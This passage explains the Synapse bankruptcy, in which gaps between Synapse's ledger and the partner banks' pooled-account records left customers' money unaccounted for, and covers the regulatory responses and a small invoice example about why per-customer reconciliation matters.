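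Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, Evolve lost access to Synapse's systems and froze payments, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. Jelena McWilliams, the bankruptcy trustee, reported in June that customers were owed about $265 million, while the banks held about $180 million for them. She later put the shortfall at between $65 million and $96 million.

The totals showed the size of the gap but not whose money was missing. In the 1,000-payment batch, the company could match each payment by its identifier. At Synapse, a bank might have one balance where Synapse's ledger had thousands, so the bank couldn't check each customer's balance. Synapse had also moved many customers' money between banks in the months before it failed, which made it harder to work out which bank owed what to whom.

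In August 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that Synapse had failed to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure they matched the banks' records. Synapse was responsible for the ledger, but by the time the gap became public it was bankrupt and could not make up the shortfall.

In September 2024, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule for many pooled accounts of this kind. Banks would have to keep records of each customer's balance, or have direct and continuous access to another company's records, and reconcile them daily. Daily reconciliation makes differences much easier to trace than if they had built up over months.

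If the provider first collects the workshop's $4,800 for invoice 2207 into a pooled account, the debit on the bank statement shows only that the provider received the money. The provider's own ledger would then be the only record linking that money to the timber supplier, so the supplier's confirmation matters more.
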